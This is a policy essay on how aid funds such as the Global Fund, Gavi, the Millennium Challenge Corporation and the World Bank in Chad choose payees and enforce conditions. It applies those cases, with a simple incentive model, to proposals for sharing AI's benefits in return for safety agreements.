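The Global Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Policy* (2018) requires the committee to include people living with HIV, people affected by tuberculosis and malaria where those diseases are a problem, and members of groups at particular risk. Charities and patients' groups choose their own representatives, so a minister can't simply appoint friendly ones. The Fund may waive the seats for groups at risk if taking one would put somebody in danger, as it might for a gay man in a country that imprisons gay men.

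This is much more precise than the UN's plan to seat beneficiaries' representatives on the steering committee of its Global Fund on AI. But representatives with a guaranteed seat may still have little influence. In Myanmar, where the health minister chaired the committee, a member of a local charity recalled that its representatives used to only listen because they didn't dare speak in front of him. They became bolder over time. In 2019, the health fund's board was also discussing how to merge these committees into national bodies without losing the patients' seats. Kamat asks in *Country Coordinating Mechanism’s Engagement with Civil Society, Key Populations & Communities* whether governments have come to dominate the committees.

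If the committee doesn't work, other groups can apply without it. The Fund may accept such applications from groups in countries that have no legitimate government, are at war or suppress civil society. It may also accept them if the committee refuses to consider a proposal to help people whom the law treats as criminals. The money comes out of the country's own allocation, so a charity can claim part of it over the government's objections.

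The Fund pays a "principal recipient", which may be a ministry, a charity or a UN agency. The recipient usually passes some of the money on to smaller organisations. The Fund has no offices in the countries it helps, so it hires Local Fund Agents, often accounting firms, to assess the recipient and check its spending.

### When the Fund chooses the payee

Since 2004 the Global Fund has been able to overrule the committee and choose the payee itself. Its *Additional Safeguard Policy* (2019) lists fraud, recent conflict and the lack of a functioning government as possible reasons. The executive director decides after staff have assessed the risks. The country keeps its allocation, and the money is still meant for the same patients.

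In August 2024 the Fund was applying this power to 29 sets of grants, which accounted for over a third of what it had paid out in its previous round, according to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Global Fund’s Additional Safeguard Policy (ASP)* (2024). National bodies such as health ministries managed 29% of the spending under these grants, compared with 75% elsewhere. Outside accountants controlled payments in 12 of the 29 sets.

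The Inspector General found that these measures had largely protected the money, kept treatment going and reduced the amount of misspent money the Fund had to reclaim. But foreign organisations charged more for overheads, and extra checks delayed payments. Some of these organisations didn't share enough information with the country committee for it to supervise them, and efforts to train national bodies to take over had disappointing results.

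Countries also find it very hard to leave the policy. By August 2024, only three had done so, and the Fund had told just 10 of the 23 countries with committees what they would have to do to leave. People in those countries, and some of the Fund's own staff, called the policy a "blacklist" or a "life sentence". *From lifelong sentence to sustainable exit* (Nyobe, 2025) reports that South Sudan had been under it for 20 years and Zimbabwe for 17. Most of the African countries affected have since learned the conditions for leaving, but the Fund will keep choosing their payees for now. If an AI fund took the same power without publishing how to end it, governments would have good reason to see it as punishment.

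### Myanmar, 2005

The Fund's grants to Myanmar, then under military rule, started in January and April 2005 and were worth $98.4 million over five years. Myanmar was detecting 97,000 new tuberculosis cases a year, and malaria killed more young children than anything else.

The Global Fund went to unusual lengths to keep its grants to Myanmar away from the army. *Termination of Grants to Myanmar* (2005) describes a "zero cash policy", under which no national body received any of the money. It went instead to the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which bought the supplies and paid health workers' travel and food costs directly, after checking that the workers weren't on American or European visa blacklists. UNDP also had to make sure the government didn't take credit for the work. The accounting firm KPMG monitored UNDP. Before deciding which organisations would take part, the Fund obtained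 the approval of the National League for Democracy, the main opposition party, so a party the army kept out of power had a say in who handled the money.

In July 2005 the government introduced new travel permits for aid workers and new checks on medical purchases. The Fund concluded that UNDP could no longer supervise the programmes, and that the government had broken a written promise of free access. It ended all three grants on 18 August. It had paid out $11.8 million, about 12% of the planned total, and expected to get much of that back.

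Myanmar's health minister replied that the travel restrictions were temporary, that the government had already relaxed them, and that the Fund had given no warning. Aidspan, an organisation that follows the Fund's work, reported that the country committee, which the minister chaired, rejected the Fund's reasons and said it "strongly deplores" the effect on people in need. Critics suspected that the United States, a major donor and opponent of the junta, had pushed for the withdrawal, according to the India Environment Portal's *Global Fund withdrawal* (2005). The Fund denied that outside pressure was the reason.

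The safeguards may have weakened the Fund's bargaining position. The army never received the grants, so it lost very little when they ended. The patients lost a great deal but couldn't make the army change its mind. If a funder bypasses a government completely, threatening to stop the money may not sway that government.

Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the European Union set up the Three Diseases Fund to fill the gap, according to the 3MDG Fund's *Description of Action* (2011). The fund started in 2006 but was too small to meet the need, and the proportion of people with HIV who received treatment remained among the lowest in the world.

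The Global Fund returned to Myanmar in 2011. Its first three new grants through the UN Office for Project Services came to $60.56 million, according to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Diagnostic Review of Global Fund Grants to Myanmar* (2012). The government still received no cash. Finance assistants travelled around the country to reimburse health workers, which worked badly in places. One person involved described an assistant who couldn't question a local medical officer's receipts without risking her job. But by 2015 the Fund was helping to treat more than 100,000 people with HIV, according to one local aid worker.

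### Zimbabwe, 2008

In 2007 the Fund deposited $12.3 million in foreign currency with Zimbabwe's central bank, the Reserve Bank. Zimbabwe's currency was collapsing, so dollars were extremely valuable to the government. The Fund complained in IRIN's *Zimbabwe* (2008) that the bank released the health programmes' money "erratically and only partially". By late 2008 the bank still owed them $7.3 million.

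The Global Fund had sent Zimbabwe large quantities of malaria medicine and planned to pay to train 27,000 people to distribute it safely. Only 495 were trained, according to KFF Health News' *Global Fund Says Zimbabwe Misused Grant, Requests Return of Money*. As a result, much of the medicine didn't reach patients. Zimbabwe had about 2.7 million cases of malaria in a population of 12 million. The Fund's inspector general warned in an interview republished by Africa Fighting Malaria that the medicine was due to expire by the middle of 2009.

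Gideon Gono, governor of the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe, told the Global Fund that the missing money went on other national priorities, according to The Zimbabwean's *RBZ pays back missing millions after Global Fund suspends Zim grants* (2008). The Fund refused to sign new grants until it got the money back. The Reserve Bank released the $7.3 million late on 6 November, the Global Fund (2008) announced the next day. The bank also agreed to let aid recipients do business in US dollars instead of having to convert them.

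Zimbabwe was asking the Fund's board for another $400 million at the time, about 55 times what the Reserve Bank was holding. The government had far more to lose than Myanmar's army had, which probably helps explain why the threat worked. It worked within a few weeks because the Fund could state exactly how much was missing and who had it.

When the Global Fund awarded Zimbabwe $37.9 million in August 2009, it moved control of the money from the state-appointed National AIDS Council to UNDP, according to KFF's *Global Fund Awards $37.9M To Zimbabwe*. Morgan Tsvangirai, the opposition leader who had by then joined the government as prime minister, treated the grant as a sign of international acceptance. The government could therefore take some credit for the grant even though the money went to a UN agency.

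### North Korea, 2018

In February 2018 the Fund announced that it would end its tuberculosis and malaria grants in North Korea that June. It paid the grants to UNICEF, which worked with the World Health Organization, so the government was not receiving the cash there either. The Fund said it could not get enough assurance about how the country was using the grants, but it did not accuse anyone of stealing them.

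Doctors who had worked in North Korea objected strongly. A patient with ordinary tuberculosis needs about six months of drugs, and stopping early can produce resistant strains that spread to other people. Putting health money in trust during a dispute is much riskier than doing the same with a central bank's reserves, because the reserves will still be there after a year, while a tuberculosis programme that stops for that long leaves patients sicker and harder to treat.

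The Fund changed course in September 2019, when it approved up to $41.7 million in new grants, again through UN agencies. A few months later North Korea closed its borders to keep out covid-19, and by March 2021 the last foreign UN staff had left. North Koreans still qualify for help with all three diseases in 2026. But a fund can't check that medicine has reached a clinic unless someone independent is allowed to visit.

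### How much money goes missing?

Charities can lose money to theft too. In late 2010 the Global Fund's inspector general reported the theft of about $4 million from its grants in Mali. The Fund ended a tuberculosis grant and suspended two malaria grants. One of the payees, a network of Malian charities, had a $14.85 million grant for bed nets. The Fund reported that Mali had imprisoned 15 people. Despite these cuts, it promised to find a new payee and keep supplying drugs to people with resistant tuberculosis.

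In January 2011 the Global Fund estimated that $34 million was unaccounted for in Mali and other countries, about a quarter of one per cent of the $13 billion it had paid out worldwide. Germany still suspended its contributions after the press reported the thefts. The low figure isn't directly comparable with Andersen and colleagues' estimate for World Bank aid, because auditors can count only the losses they find, and the Fund's auditors hadn't examined every country.

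The Fund's investigators also found bribery in Cambodia, where two mosquito-net manufacturers paid about $410,000 in commissions to officials in the national malaria programme. As in Iraq, officials made money from their power to choose a supplier.

### A special rule for neglected patients

Some governments can afford to treat a disease but neglect the people who have it. They may arrest people who inject drugs rather than give them clean needles. The Fund has an exception for these patients, called the NGO rule after the non-governmental organisations that receive the money.

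The Global Fund's NGO rule covers upper-middle-income countries that have a high burden of HIV but are not on the OECD's list of aid-eligible countries. The Fund can pay charities there if patients face proven barriers to getting help, such as hostile laws, but it cannot give any of the money directly to the government. The rule is a clear example of separating a beneficiary's standing from their government's.

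The rule has helped very few people. Only one country had qualified under it by the time the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association looked at Romania's exclusion in *The impact of the Global Fund’s Eligibility Policy on access of KAPs*. A charity in Russia received a grant, but its project ended in December 2017 after Russia's national income rose briefly, according to Aidspan. Russia has since become a high-income country and lost its eligibility altogether. It still has a high burden of HIV, and higher oil prices didn't make its state clinics more welcoming to people who use drugs. Because Russia lost eligibility by becoming a high-income country, its charities can't receive the final grant that the Fund offers to some other countries when they become ineligible.

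### Poor people in richer countries

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poorer countries buy childhood vaccines and relies more heavily on average income to decide who qualifies. In 2025 a country generally qualified if its income per head had averaged no more than $1,820 over three years. These countries normally pay part of the cost, and their share rises as they get richer. The poorest pay 20 cents a dose. After a country crosses the income limit, it has about eight years to take over the full price.

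Suppose a country vaccinates a million babies a year with three doses each, at $3 a dose. The vaccines cost $9 million a year. At 20 cents a dose, the government would pay $600,000 and Gavi would pay the rest. By the time Gavi's support ended, the government would be paying fifteen times as much for the same vaccines. The gradual increase gives its finance ministry years to prepare, which Myanmar's clinics never had.

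Shared payment also makes patients depend on their government paying its share. The Republic of Congo failed to pay its agreed share of programmes supported by the Global Fund, and its hospitals ran out of HIV and tuberculosis drugs. Nyobe describes how the Fund responded in 2017 by taking over the decision about who would be paid.

A country's average income can also rise a lot without helping its poorest people. The economist Andy Sumner estimated in 2010 that nearly three-quarters of the world's poor lived in middle-income countries, mainly because a few very large countries, such as India and Nigeria, had become middle-income. Gavi has made exceptions to its rules: it gave Nigeria until 2028 to take over its own vaccine costs, and it now offers limited help to some middle-income countries that don't qualify for its main programme.

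The Global Fund's disease test allows funding for some countries that an income limit like Gavi's would exclude. Equatorial Guinea still qualifies for all three diseases, even though oil has raised its average income well above the limit. South Africa also qualifies for HIV and tuberculosis, and the Global Fund (2026) has offered it up to about $403 million over three years for those diseases and its health system. That is at most about $50 for each of the roughly eight million South Africans living with HIV. The offer came with plans for South Africa to move off the Fund's support. India and Guatemala received similar signals along with relatively deep cuts, according to Djoko Kamgain (2026).

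If a fund used national average income to decide who qualifies, a family in a slum could lose its whole payment at once because other people in the country had become rich. A dividend paid to individuals would avoid this problem if it used each person's own income to decide who was paid first. A fund that has only national averages could reduce its payments over several years, as Gavi does.

### Less to share in 2026

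The Fund asks donors for new money every three years. Its latest appeal raised $12.64 billion, down from $15.7 billion in the previous one, according to a February statement from the Global Fund (2026). Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports that the Fund had already cut $1.43 billion from grants promised for 2023 to 2025. A country that had met every condition could still lose money because a donor government decided to give less.

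The Global Fund's new allocations are 17.9% lower than its original ones for the previous round. The Fund changed its formula to protect the poorest countries, and their share of the money rose from 40.2% to 42.6%, according to its *Grant Cycle 8* (2026). Those shares work out to about $5.3 billion in the previous round and $4.6 billion in the new one, so the poorest countries' allocation still fell by roughly $700 million.

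Other choices were more political. The Fund's board, where donors and recipients vote in separate groups, set aside $260 million for priorities that national grants tend to miss. The United States did not support this decision, according to sources cited in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026). The priorities include work with community groups and work on legal and social barriers to treatment. A government that causes those barriers is unlikely to pay for this work itself.

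### American agreements with governments

The United States pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund in the latest appeal, down from $6 billion in the previous one. In June 2025 the US government announced that it would stop funding Gavi, which raised a little over $9 billion that month against a target of $11.9 billion.

In its *America First Global Health Strategy* of September 2025, the State Department complained that only about 40% of American health aid went to supplies and front-line health workers, and the rest to management, technical help and overheads. It planned to rely much less on non-governmental organisations and sign agreements with governments, which would gradually take over the cost of medicines and staff.

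Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, or around $6 a year for each Kenyan, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Nigeria signed a larger agreement later that month, under which the United States would provide nearly $2.1 billion and Nigeria about $3 billion.

The promises of extra domestic spending are meant to stop governments from using American money to replace their own, but these promises are hard to enforce because money is fungible. Still, paying ministries could solve some of the problems that the Fund's inspector general found. A health ministry that manages its own programme gains experience and doesn't have to pay a foreign charity's overheads.

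The main risk is to people whose own government doesn't want to treat them. The two governments negotiate these agreements, so patients don't get the reserved seats they have on the Global Fund's country committees. A clinic for gay men or drug users may lose its American grant and have only a hostile ministry to ask for a replacement. Countries on very bad terms with Washington may get no agreement, however many of their people are ill.

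The United States has also sought things other than better health in return, including access to health data and quick delivery of samples when a dangerous disease breaks out. A consumer group challenged the data-sharing part of Kenya's agreement over patients' privacy, and the country's High Court suspended that part about a week after the signing. Nigeria's agreement particularly emphasises Christian health providers, and the United States kept the right to pause or end any programme it decides is not in its national interest.

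## Do conditions on payments hold?

Conditions on payments often fail because recipients doubt that they will be paid for complying, or expect to be paid even if they don't. Chad promised to spend most of its oil money on things like schools and roads in return for the World Bank's help with a pipeline. Two years after the oil began to flow, it changed the law on how the money was spent, and in 2008 it paid off the Bank with less than two weeks' revenue. Conditions have worked better when the reward was large and the recipient trusted the payer, as when Slovakia reformed to join the European Union. Proposals to share AI's benefits with countries that accept safety rules depend on the same trust, which may be hard for a frontier AI state to earn if it can switch off access at any moment.

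### When complying pays

A payer can choose recipients by what they have already done, as a university awards scholarships based on exam results. Or it can pay a government that promises to change, and stop paying if the government breaks its promise.

A simple model shows when a government would keep such a promise. Let *P* be the value of the payment and *c* the cost of complying. The payer may not reward everyone who complies, so let *r* be the chance of being paid after complying. It may not punish everyone who cheats either, so let *q* be the chance of losing the payment after a breach. A government that complies can expect *rP* − *c*, and one that cheats can expect (1 − *q*)*P*. Complying is the better choice only if:

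(*r* + *q* − 1)*P* > *c*

Suppose the payment is worth 100, complying costs 30, and the payer punishes half of all breaches.

| Chance of being paid after complying | Expected gain from complying | Expected gain from cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 50 | Comply |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 40 | 50 | Cheat |

The recipient's distrust of the payer matters as much as enforcement, because *r* and *q* have the same weight in the formula. At *r* = 0.7, the payer could make compliance worthwhile by punishing more than 60% of breaches or by raising the payment above 150. But if *r* and *q* add up to 1 or less, no payment is large enough, since a government that cheats is at least as likely to be paid as one that complies.

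Real governments also care about their voters and about payments in later years. A president who expects to receive the money for another decade has more to lose than one who expects to be overthrown next spring.

### Choosing recipients by their record

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives large grants to poorer countries, chooses its partners largely by their record. It scores countries on 22 indicators, most of which compare a country with others at a similar income. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a country to pass at least 11 indicators, including personal freedom and either control of corruption or government accountability.

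To pass most indicators, a country has to score above the median for its income group, so about half the group fails each one. A country whose score stays the same can go from passing to failing because others improved, and no government can know in advance exactly what score it will need.

Governments do try to meet the conditions. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on how to get from the scorecard to a grant, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The next month, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that Liberia had passed with 12 indicators, one more than the minimum. It did very badly on employment opportunities and the protection of natural resources. The office shows that the grants attract officials' attention, but officials can focus on raising the score rather than improving what it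 measures.

The agency calls its influence on would-be partners the "MCC effect". Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher tested it in *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012) by comparing changes in corruption control between countries that could hope for the money and countries that could not. They found a strong effect just after the United States announced the scheme. The effect weakened as countries became less certain when they would be paid and how much, as the model predicts when *r* falls.

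Passing the scorecard does not guarantee a grant. MCC's board also considers its available funds and whether a grant would advance "America First" priorities, such as openings for US companies and secure supply chains. On 17 December 2025 it selected one country, Ecuador, to develop a new grant agreement (Federal Register, 2025). The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* reports that the tests had just changed. Countries used to fail if they did badly on corruption, whatever their other scores, but they can now pass on accountability instead. Critics had long complained that the corruption score relied on surveys of people's impressions, so the old test was not obviously better. But a government that had spent years preparing for it might wonder whether the test will change again.

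Even a signed agreement may not be safe. In April 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office decided to shut MCC down, which left Nepal unsure about a $697 million package of roads and power lines. *US pulls MCC Nepal Compact back from the brink* (Giri, 2025) reported that the administration decided that summer to continue the package. Mongolia's water project was paused, although the US embassy described it as on time, on budget and 87% complete in a statement published by Nyamdari (2025). Mongolia could not have prevented the pause by building faster or scoring higher. Other countries lost their programmes altogether, according to Devex's *Scoop*.

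An AI fund could use a scorecard to choose payees, but the scorecard would be a poor way to choose beneficiaries, because a child in Eritrea can't raise her country's score for personal freedom.

### Chad's promise

In 2000 Chad had about 8.5 million people and an average income of around a dollar a day. It also had oil but no coast. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to build a pipeline through Cameroon to the sea, but the companies and their banks would go ahead only with an international development agency as a partner. The World Bank Group provided only about 9% of the original budget, but it had great influence over Chad before construction began because its partners insisted on its involvement.

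The Bank's main condition was that Chad pass a law on how to spend the royalties and dividends from the oil, which it did in 1999. The table shows where each $100 was supposed to go.

| Use | From $100 of royalties | From $100 of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Savings for future generations | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Priority sectors, such as health, education and roads | $72.00 | $76.50 |
| The oil-producing region | $4.50 | Nothing |
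| General budget | $13.50 | $13.50 |

The companies paid the money into an escrow account in London, which released it only on agreed terms. Lenders were repaid from it first. In Chad, a nine-member committee had to approve spending proposals. A supreme court judge chaired it, and the other members were four people from civil society, two members of parliament, the head of the treasury and the director of the regional central bank. The committee could object to a proposal but could not enforce its decisions.

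In August 2000, Chad spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment, an early sign of trouble. The government answered that the agreement did not cover the bonus. Bretton Woods Project's *Chad Cameroon oil and poverty reduction don't mix* (2003) warned that none of the oil project's seven levels of monitoring worked. Only Exxon could follow the project from day to day, and the outside advisers could not make anyone act on their advice.

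Oil money began to arrive late that year, sooner than planned, and rising prices made it far larger than expected. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. Meanwhile the war in Darfur, in neighbouring Sudan, spread instability into Chad. Rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and again in 2008. President Idriss Déby wanted to buy weapons, but the law left him little oil money for them.

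During 2005 the government pressed the Bank to let it change the law, and the Bank urged it to give the arrangement more time. On 29 December the government changed the law anyway. It abolished the savings fund, took the $36 million in it and made security a priority sector. A week later the Bank stopped paying out on all its projects in Chad and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account.

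The freeze was weaker than it looked because it depended on the oil companies continuing to pay into the account. At Chad's request, and with a waiver from the lenders, they stopped for a time. Someone involved later said that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper", according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

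Under a new deal in July 2006, the Bank accepted the end of the savings fund, and Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, which no longer included security. GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reported campaigners' objection that the deal did not repair the damage. In 2007 Chad spent only about 58% on those sectors, because military spending had risen sharply. In August 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans for the oil programme early. Chad paid the full $65.7 million, about twelve days' revenue, the next month.

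The Bank punished the breach quickly, but it had little left to withhold. Before construction, Chad could not get a pipeline without the Bank. By 2005 the pipeline existed, and the oil companies wanted to keep it running. Déby also had more reason not to comply, because he thought he needed the money to survive a war. The Global Fund's suspension of new grants to Zimbabwe worked the same year the Bank gave up on Chad, but Zimbabwe was asking for far more money than it had kept.

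The Bank's evaluators concluded that the programme had failed in its main aim of reducing poverty and improving government, chiefly because Chad's leaders were not committed to it. Corruption and the rule of law got worse. More children went to primary school, but the quality of teaching fell, and infant mortality rose. Chad also put up new public buildings that it could not use because it had not budgeted to run them, and a rule about how much to spend on a sector could not prevent that.

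But the evaluators thought that Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank, and that the companies would have built the pipeline anyway a year or two later, with weaker protection for the environment. The evaluators worked for the Bank, so they had some reason to look for benefits, but their conclusion is plausible. People living near the pipeline complained in 2011 to CAO, the ombudsman for the Bank's private-sector arm. Their dispute over oil revenue was still unresolved nine years later, according to CAO's *Compliance Appraisal*.

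An AI fund would start with more leverage than the Bank, because the money would come from abroad and the fund could withhold next year's payment. It would lose that leverage if it handed over a large endowment at the start or paid for a data centre that the recipient could then run without help.

### Why payers don't enforce their own rules

The Bank's quick response to Chad was unusual. Payers often have the power to stop a payment and decide not to use it.

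One reason conditions fail is that donors want something else from the recipient. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that, on average, a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it held a seat, and its aid from the UN by 8%. The increase was larger in years when the Council had important decisions to make, and it disappeared soon after the country left. A country's need for aid doesn't follow that timetable, so the most likely explanation is that the United States was paying for votes.

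Countries that receive more aid also seem to face weaker conditions. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) that the IMF attached about 30% fewer conditions to loans to countries on the UN Security Council. A frontier AI state could easily do the same. If it needed an ally's minerals or military bases, it might overlook an unsafe data centre there while insisting on strict inspections in a country it needed less.

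Aid agency staff have their own reasons to keep paying. Spending the year's budget lets a manager show finished projects and avoid angering the recipient government or risking a smaller budget next year. Jakob Svensson's *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003) found no link between how much a country reformed and how much of its loan the World Bank paid out. The economist Paul Collier has described how Kenya's government sold the Bank the same agricultural reform several times in about fifteen years.

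Svensson proposed setting aside money for a group of countries and dividing it according to how well each performed. If one government broke its promise, the manager could give its share to another, so enforcing the rule would not leave money unspent. This would probably raise *q*. But like Pogge's idea of spending blocked money in other countries, it fits badly with a personal claim to a share of AI's gains.

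Many payers also hesitate to stop the money because that would hurt people who broke no rule. They can instead bypass the government by sending the money around it. In *Bypass or Engage?* (2013), Simone Dietrich found that donors sent a larger share of their aid this way in badly governed countries. She later found that donors differ a good deal even with the same recipient. The United States, Britain and Sweden, which make more use of private providers at home, are quicker to bypass a government than France, Germany or Japan.

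A threat to bypass a government is weaker when only some donors carry it out. If half of a country's donors turn to charities and the other half keep paying the treasury, the government loses less than either group intended. And because money is fungible, a government can benefit from a charity's clinic by spending less on its own clinics.

Still, a milder penalty can deter more than a harsher one if the payer is more willing to use it. Suppose a government values money paid to its treasury at 100 and the same money paid through charities at 40. If the payer threatens to stop all payments but does so after only half of breaches, a government that cheats can expect 50 on average. If the payer instead threatens to switch to charities and does so after 90% of breaches, the government can expect 46. The difference is small, but under the second threat the people the money is for would keep their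 clinics whether or not the payer switches.

### Where conditions have worked

The European Union has had more success than most payers because it could offer membership. In 1997 its leaders invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to the first round of membership talks but left out their neighbour Slovakia, because Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government did not meet their democratic standards. Mečiar lost power after an election the next year, and the new government carried out enough reforms for Slovakia to join in 2004, on the same day as the other three.

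Membership was worth a great deal to Slovakia, and the EU had just shown that it would refuse a country that fell short. Slovaks could also see that countries that met the tests were moving forward, so all three terms on the left of the formula were high. Many Slovak voters also wanted the reforms for their own sake, so the EU was helping one side of an existing domestic argument. Chad's leaders faced no such pressure from voters who could remove them.

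The EU's influence weakens once a country has joined. Hungary moved away from the standards it had met to join, and in 2022 the EU froze billions of euros of its funding. Carnegie and Marinov found that the benefits of European aid for democracy also faded when the extra money stopped. Payments may need to continue for as long as the payer wants the condition kept.

Payers can also spoil an agreement that the recipient is keeping. In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid $56 million for reductions Indonesia had already made. The two countries signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway paid.

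### Safety rules in return for AI's benefits

Frontier AI states may want other countries to accept rules on developing dangerous AI. A country that restrains its own developers bears the burden itself, while every country shares the safety. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the restraint to others. Dennis and colleagues suggest changing this incentive by offering AI's benefits only to countries that join a safety agreement. They compare their proposal to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

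*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) describes what the United States might offer other states, from money to monitored use of its best models. In return, those states might stop dangerous capabilities from spreading or give up some high-risk development. Justen also thinks such deals could protect an American lead, which might give American developers time to slow down and do more safety work. A rival, though, would probably see that lead as the danger.

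*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes rules that such a deal could support. The proposed treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Government safety institutes would have to inspect any model above it, and states would have to pause the model's development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. One way to attract countries that are not at the frontier is to share AI resources. Another is to restrict members' trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the standards.

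A country with no advanced AI developers gives up little by promising to inspect them, so even a modest payment might persuade it to sign. Its promise would still help, because it would stop a developer from moving there to escape the rules. But the countries whose restraint matters most would have to give up the most. Justen doubts that money or other ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop its most advanced work, and thinks the United States might have to share real power over the technology, such as a veto on important decisions.

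A breach of a safety rule may also be much harder to detect than a coup or an amended law. In the model, *q* is the chance that inspectors detect a breach multiplied by the chance that the payer then acts. If each is 70%, *q* is 49%. Scholefield and colleagues list ways to improve detection, including records of who owns AI chips, reports from cloud companies, satellite images and inspections of data centres. They also note that developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computing power, so inspectors would have to keep revising the limit.

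Neither side fully kept an earlier bargain of this kind. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised it fuel oil and two nuclear reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The freeze held for eight years. But fuel deliveries often came late, and by 2002, a year before the target date for the first reactor, builders had only begun to pour its concrete. That autumn the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed. Each side could cite the other's failures as a reason not to keep its own promises, and historians still argue about who was more to blame.

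An AI agreement might become less believable just as it becomes more valuable. Justen warns that a country with extremely advanced AI might be able to break its promises at little cost. Other governments that foresaw this would put *r* near zero, however large the promised payment. The two sides could build trust while they still need each other by keeping small promises first and moving in stages that either side can reverse. Justen does not claim to know how to keep a promise believable after that.

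If the United States pays countries to give up dangerous AI projects, a government might also start one to be paid to stop. A fund could reduce this temptation by offering the same terms to countries that never had a project, although that would cost more.

### When an offer becomes coercion

A country offered extra money for accepting inspections can refuse and be no worse off than before, unlike a country threatened with losing something it already relies on. Telling an offer from a threat is hard because it depends on what the country would have had otherwise. For example, an offer to lift trade restrictions that the payer itself imposed is really a threat, and close to the gatekeeping Pakistan has warned about.

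Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see benefit sharing as a form of soft power in the contest between the United States and China. They fear it will strengthen those two countries and leave other countries choosing between suppliers. They would like poorer countries to bargain together, or behind a country with a large market such as India. This would make it harder for a frontier AI state to impose terms one country at a time.

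Conditions can be unfair even when everyone accepts them freely. Most countries signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but divided it into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has caused growing resentment. An AI treaty that let two countries build the most powerful systems and paid the others to stay behind could cause the same resentment.

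Supporters of conditions can reply that an unsafe AI system may harm people in countries that had no part in building it. A government has no right to impose that risk on its neighbours, so asking it to accept inspections is different from asking for its vote at the UN. This is a good defence of rules that reduce danger to others, especially if the frontier AI states obey them too, but not of everything a payer might call a safety rule. A ban on building competing models, or a requirement to use one company's cloud, could protect the payer's profits while doing little for safety.

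The reply is also weaker if people already have a claim to a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone is owed a significant benefit from advanced AI. If they are right, withholding all of it from a farmer because her government refused an inspection would deny her something she was owed. A fund could avoid this by paying individuals an unconditional minimum and attaching safety conditions only to an additional payment to governments.

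That would be fairer, but it would weaken the incentive. If 60 of the original 100 were unconditional, only 40 would remain at stake. With *r* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5, the left side of the formula would be 16, below the cost of 30. Both chances would have to be about 0.9 for complying to be worth the cost. So a fund that protects ordinary people from their governments' decisions needs better inspectors and a more reliable payer than one that doesn't.

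### Is access easier to withdraw than cash?

That depends on the form in which a country receives it.

| Benefit | What the payer can take back |
|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's own servers | All further use, immediately |
| Cash in instalments | Payments not yet made |
| Cash in one lump sum | Usually nothing, unless a bank freezes it |
| A model the recipient has downloaded | Nothing |

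If a country uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access within minutes. Once a country has downloaded a model, nobody can make it give the copy back. Dennis and colleagues point out that this is true even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Cash falls between the two, because the payer can stop future payments but the government can keep what it has already received.

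A benefit that is easy to withdraw makes punishment more likely, but it is also less reliable. Justen points out that a payer therefore needs more credibility when it offers access than when it offers money. If switching from cash to access raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowered *r* from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side of the formula would fall from 40 to 30. The recipient would no longer gain by complying, even though the payer's threat was stronger.

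The threat of losing access may also be weaker than it looks. A government that fears being cut off will keep a second supplier or a downloadable model ready, so it has less to lose. Access is technically easiest to withdraw from a government that hasn't prepared, but if its hospitals depend on the system, cutting it off could kill patients. The payer might then hesitate for the same reason that the Security Council could not stop Iraq's food.

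Money can give both sides more security if neither of them holds it. A fund could deposit three years of payments with a neutral trustee, who would release each year's share after inspectors confirmed that the recipient country had kept the rules. The recipient would know that the money existed, and the payer would know that a cheating government could not collect it. Unlike Chad's account in London, this one would hold all the money before the agreement began, so nobody could get around the conditions by sending the money somewhere else. The rules for release would have to be precise, because a trustee with wide discretion would give each side a new reason for distrust.

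## Who should vote on the money, and what if members stop paying?

A country that pays a large part of a fund's budget can influence it by withholding money, however few votes it has. The United States has one vote out of 193 in the UN General Assembly, but it is supposed to pay 22% of the regular budget. It paid nothing in 2025, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts. Several funds shared by rich and poor countries have voting rules that require both groups to agree, but these rules can't make anyone pay. A fund is safest from a country's exit if it collects money or company shares while that country still wants to join.

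### How the UN divides its bill

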